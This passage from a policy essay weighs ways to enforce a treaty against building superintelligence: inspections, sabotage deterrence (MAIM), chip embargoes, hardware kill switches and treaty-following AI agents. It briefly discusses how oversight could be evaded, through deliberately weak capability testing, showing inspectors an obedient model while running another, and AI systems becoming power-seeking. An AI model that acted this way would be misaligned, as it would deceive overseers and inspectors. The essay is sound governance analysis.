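Even good intelligence can produce many false accusations when violations are rare. Suppose ten of 200 unexplained sites hide forbidden work, and analysts flag 90% of those ten and 5% of the other 190. They would flag nine violating sites and nine or ten legal ones, so a government that bombed every flagged site would be wrong about half the time.

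Inspections would make such errors much less damaging. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, enough to visit every flagged site in this example even if all were in one country. The agreement could survive the embarrassment of a false accusation that led only to an inspection, but a mistaken strike might end it, particularly if people died. Governments would need to use these inspections regularly, which they have not done under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so that a request did not seem hostile.

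MIRI responds to doubts about enforcement by arguing that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to act. This is plausible if the violator is a small country with no powerful allies, but much less certain if it is China or the United States, because a country that attacked either one would have to consider an uncertain AI disaster worse than an immediate risk of nuclear war. The risk of war helped keep the United States from bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, even though North Korea had not yet tested a nuclear bomb.

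### Deterrence by sabotage

States might attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that made a bid for AI dominance could expect rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeded. They might begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, then bomb data centers and eventually threaten other targets. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of revenge, MAIM deters a state by threatening to stop its project.

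*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states could end up sabotaging each other's AI projects by default, and cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program as a precedent. This situation would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to treat fully autonomous AI research as a red line that would justify sabotage if crossed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that laboratories will automate research gradually, so there may be no single moment when they cross the line. It also points out that the argument is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals open their laboratories to inspection, but without inspection a government may not know when to carry out the threat.

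Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with vague limits. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, and nobody has taken down the grid. The comparison is weak because a blackout is sudden and obvious, while a company can automate its research slowly and in private. Their better reply is that, according to most forecasts, going from automated research to superintelligence would take months or years, which would leave time to respond.

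Sabotage might also only delay a project, because developers can restart training from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM*, had not yet seen a war game in which even military strikes halted AI development. That sample is small and informal, but Abecassis also co-wrote MIRI's draft, which relies on similar attacks as a last resort. The draft would make them more effective by setting an earlier limit and gathering most chips in known places, but a secret site would have escaped this process.

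Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its AI project whether it stops or is sabotaged, so it might as well try to build it. Suppose success is worth 10, stopping is worth nothing and sabotage works nine times in ten. Racing is then worth 1 on average, or less if a failed attempt brings further losses. But if the rival also stops, and mutual restraint is worth 3, stopping becomes the better choice. The threat of sabotage is therefore a stronger deterrent when it supports an agreement that each side values.

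Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this. They say basic deterrence needs no treaty, but more stable forms would include verification and enforcement. They also argue that a state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would slow it down.

Mistakes would still be dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. Officials could also miss a real breakthrough, just as many in Washington failed to foresee the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek. If each side expected the other to strike on weak evidence, both would have a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that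 agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. The steps would reduce it, but only if both sides knew about them. *Against racing to AGI* points out that key decision-makers must already believe in MAIM for it to work. Otherwise, they may see sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

Experts disagree about how likely sabotage is to slow AI. Wildeford is skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney considers a case in which the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would fear being left powerless, a 60% chance that it would then carry out effective attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Although each step is more likely than not, multiplying the probabilities gives only about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it would delay AI by at least six months. These figures are his personal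 judgments.

### Cutting off chips

Trade penalties are more credible, because a government can refuse to sell chips without risking a war. Under MIRI's draft, members could normally buy chips from each other but would need approval from both the United States and China to buy chipmaking machines. Members would usually refuse to sell either to non-members, and could also stop them from renting chips in foreign data centers.

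An embargo would work too slowly to stop the suspected data center, which already has its 10,000 chips. It would mainly prevent the country from replacing them or building a larger site. It would also do little to the United States, which designs most of the best chips. China already faces American chip controls, so threatening more would put less pressure on it than on a country that could buy freely. If a treaty first lifted some of those controls, China would have something to lose by cheating. American officials might not accept that bargain, because China would keep the chips it bought before it was caught.

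MIRI also tries to stop states from leaving the agreement with their chips. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it left. It could still face attack after leaving if it tried to build superintelligence. MIRI acknowledges that these terms go beyond those of earlier treaties. They might make a government think harder before joining, but one that had decided to race would have little reason to disarm before leaving.

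### Automatic brakes

A penalty is more credible if it takes effect without a new political decision. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment published an analysis of if-then commitments, which specify in advance what a developer must do if its AI reaches a certain capability. Two governments could make a similar pact. If either country's tests showed that a model could carry out AI research without human help, for example, both would pause training until they agreed on safeguards.

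Governments would have to do little under such a pact until the warning sign appeared, so it could attract those that do not yet fear superintelligence. But each government would have to report test results that would stop its own companies, and a company could avoid the trigger by testing badly. MIRI adds that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. By the time a test detected the danger, the model would already exist and someone could steal it.

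Engineers could instead build enforcement into the hardware. MIRI suggests chips that work only while several governments keep renewing their approval, or switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centers. If approval lasted 30 days, a government that refused inspectors would lose the use of its chips within a month, without a military strike. The return of UN sanctions under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal worked in a similar way.

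A mistaken shutdown would be easier to reverse than a mistaken strike, provided it did not destroy the chips. But each country would be letting a rival shut down computers that its economy and perhaps its armed forces relied on, and the rival could do so in an unrelated crisis. Chip security is also not yet good enough to stop a determined government from removing the lock. The draft therefore leaves these locks and switches as options, but it does require owners to turn off chips when inspectors cannot tell what they are doing.

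### AI that refuses to break a treaty

Some legal scholars have proposed treaty-following AI, meaning AI agents trained to refuse tasks that would violate their country's treaties. Such an agent might refuse to write code for a forbidden training run or to falsify a report to inspectors. Delaney discusses a related idea, in which the United States would design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a new AI without that rule.

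Automation might remove a safeguard against violations, because a secret project that relied mostly on AI agents would have fewer potential whistleblowers. The agents could replace that safeguard by refusing to take part. The state would then have to find human staff or train different agents, which would take time and might attract attention.

The weakness of treaty-following AI is that the government most tempted to cheat would control its training. That government could show inspectors an obedient model and secretly use another, or divide the forbidden work into tasks that each looked harmless. An honest agent could also misread an ambiguous treaty and refuse legal work. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents do not behave reliably enough for a treaty to depend on them. Treaty-following AI might slow a violation, but other countries would still need to check which models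 a government was using and be able to penalize cheating.

### Whether a strict treaty gives too much power to a few

Strict enforcement would give a great deal of power to whoever controlled it. MIRI's draft would let Washington and Beijing amend the agreement without a vote by the other members, while the book's draft would let any member block an amendment. MIRI argues that a two-country council reflects where power already lies and can act faster. Other countries might see it as letting two rivals control a technology everyone depends on, and might refuse to join unless those rivals forced them to.

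Governments could also abuse the agreement at home, since it would have them monitor researchers and control large collections of chips. MIRI acknowledges this risk but says the current path is worse, because it could give perhaps one to ten people control of superintelligence. This argument is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because citizens would live under the surveillance for years before it prevented anything. MIRI suggests limiting officials' powers and making their decisions more transparent, but the draft leaves most of those protections to national law.

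*Against racing to AGI* warns that sabotage without a treaty might also concentrate power by helping a small group take control through AI. It argues that states under threat of sabotage would want AI systems that strongly favored their own side, which could make the systems more likely to seek power.

People who prefer narrower agreements would start with incident reports, shared tests or limits on specific dangerous uses. MIRI objects that waiting would let more chips spread and give states time to build secret data centers. But MIRI also outlines a gradual route. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure. They would then exchange yearly confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. Limits on training would come later.

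The penalties for breaking these early promises could be equally modest. If China failed to report a training run, for example, the United States could withhold its own next report. Both sides could find this threat credible because it would be easy to carry out. But such a small penalty would not stop a government that thought one more training run would give it a decisive lead.
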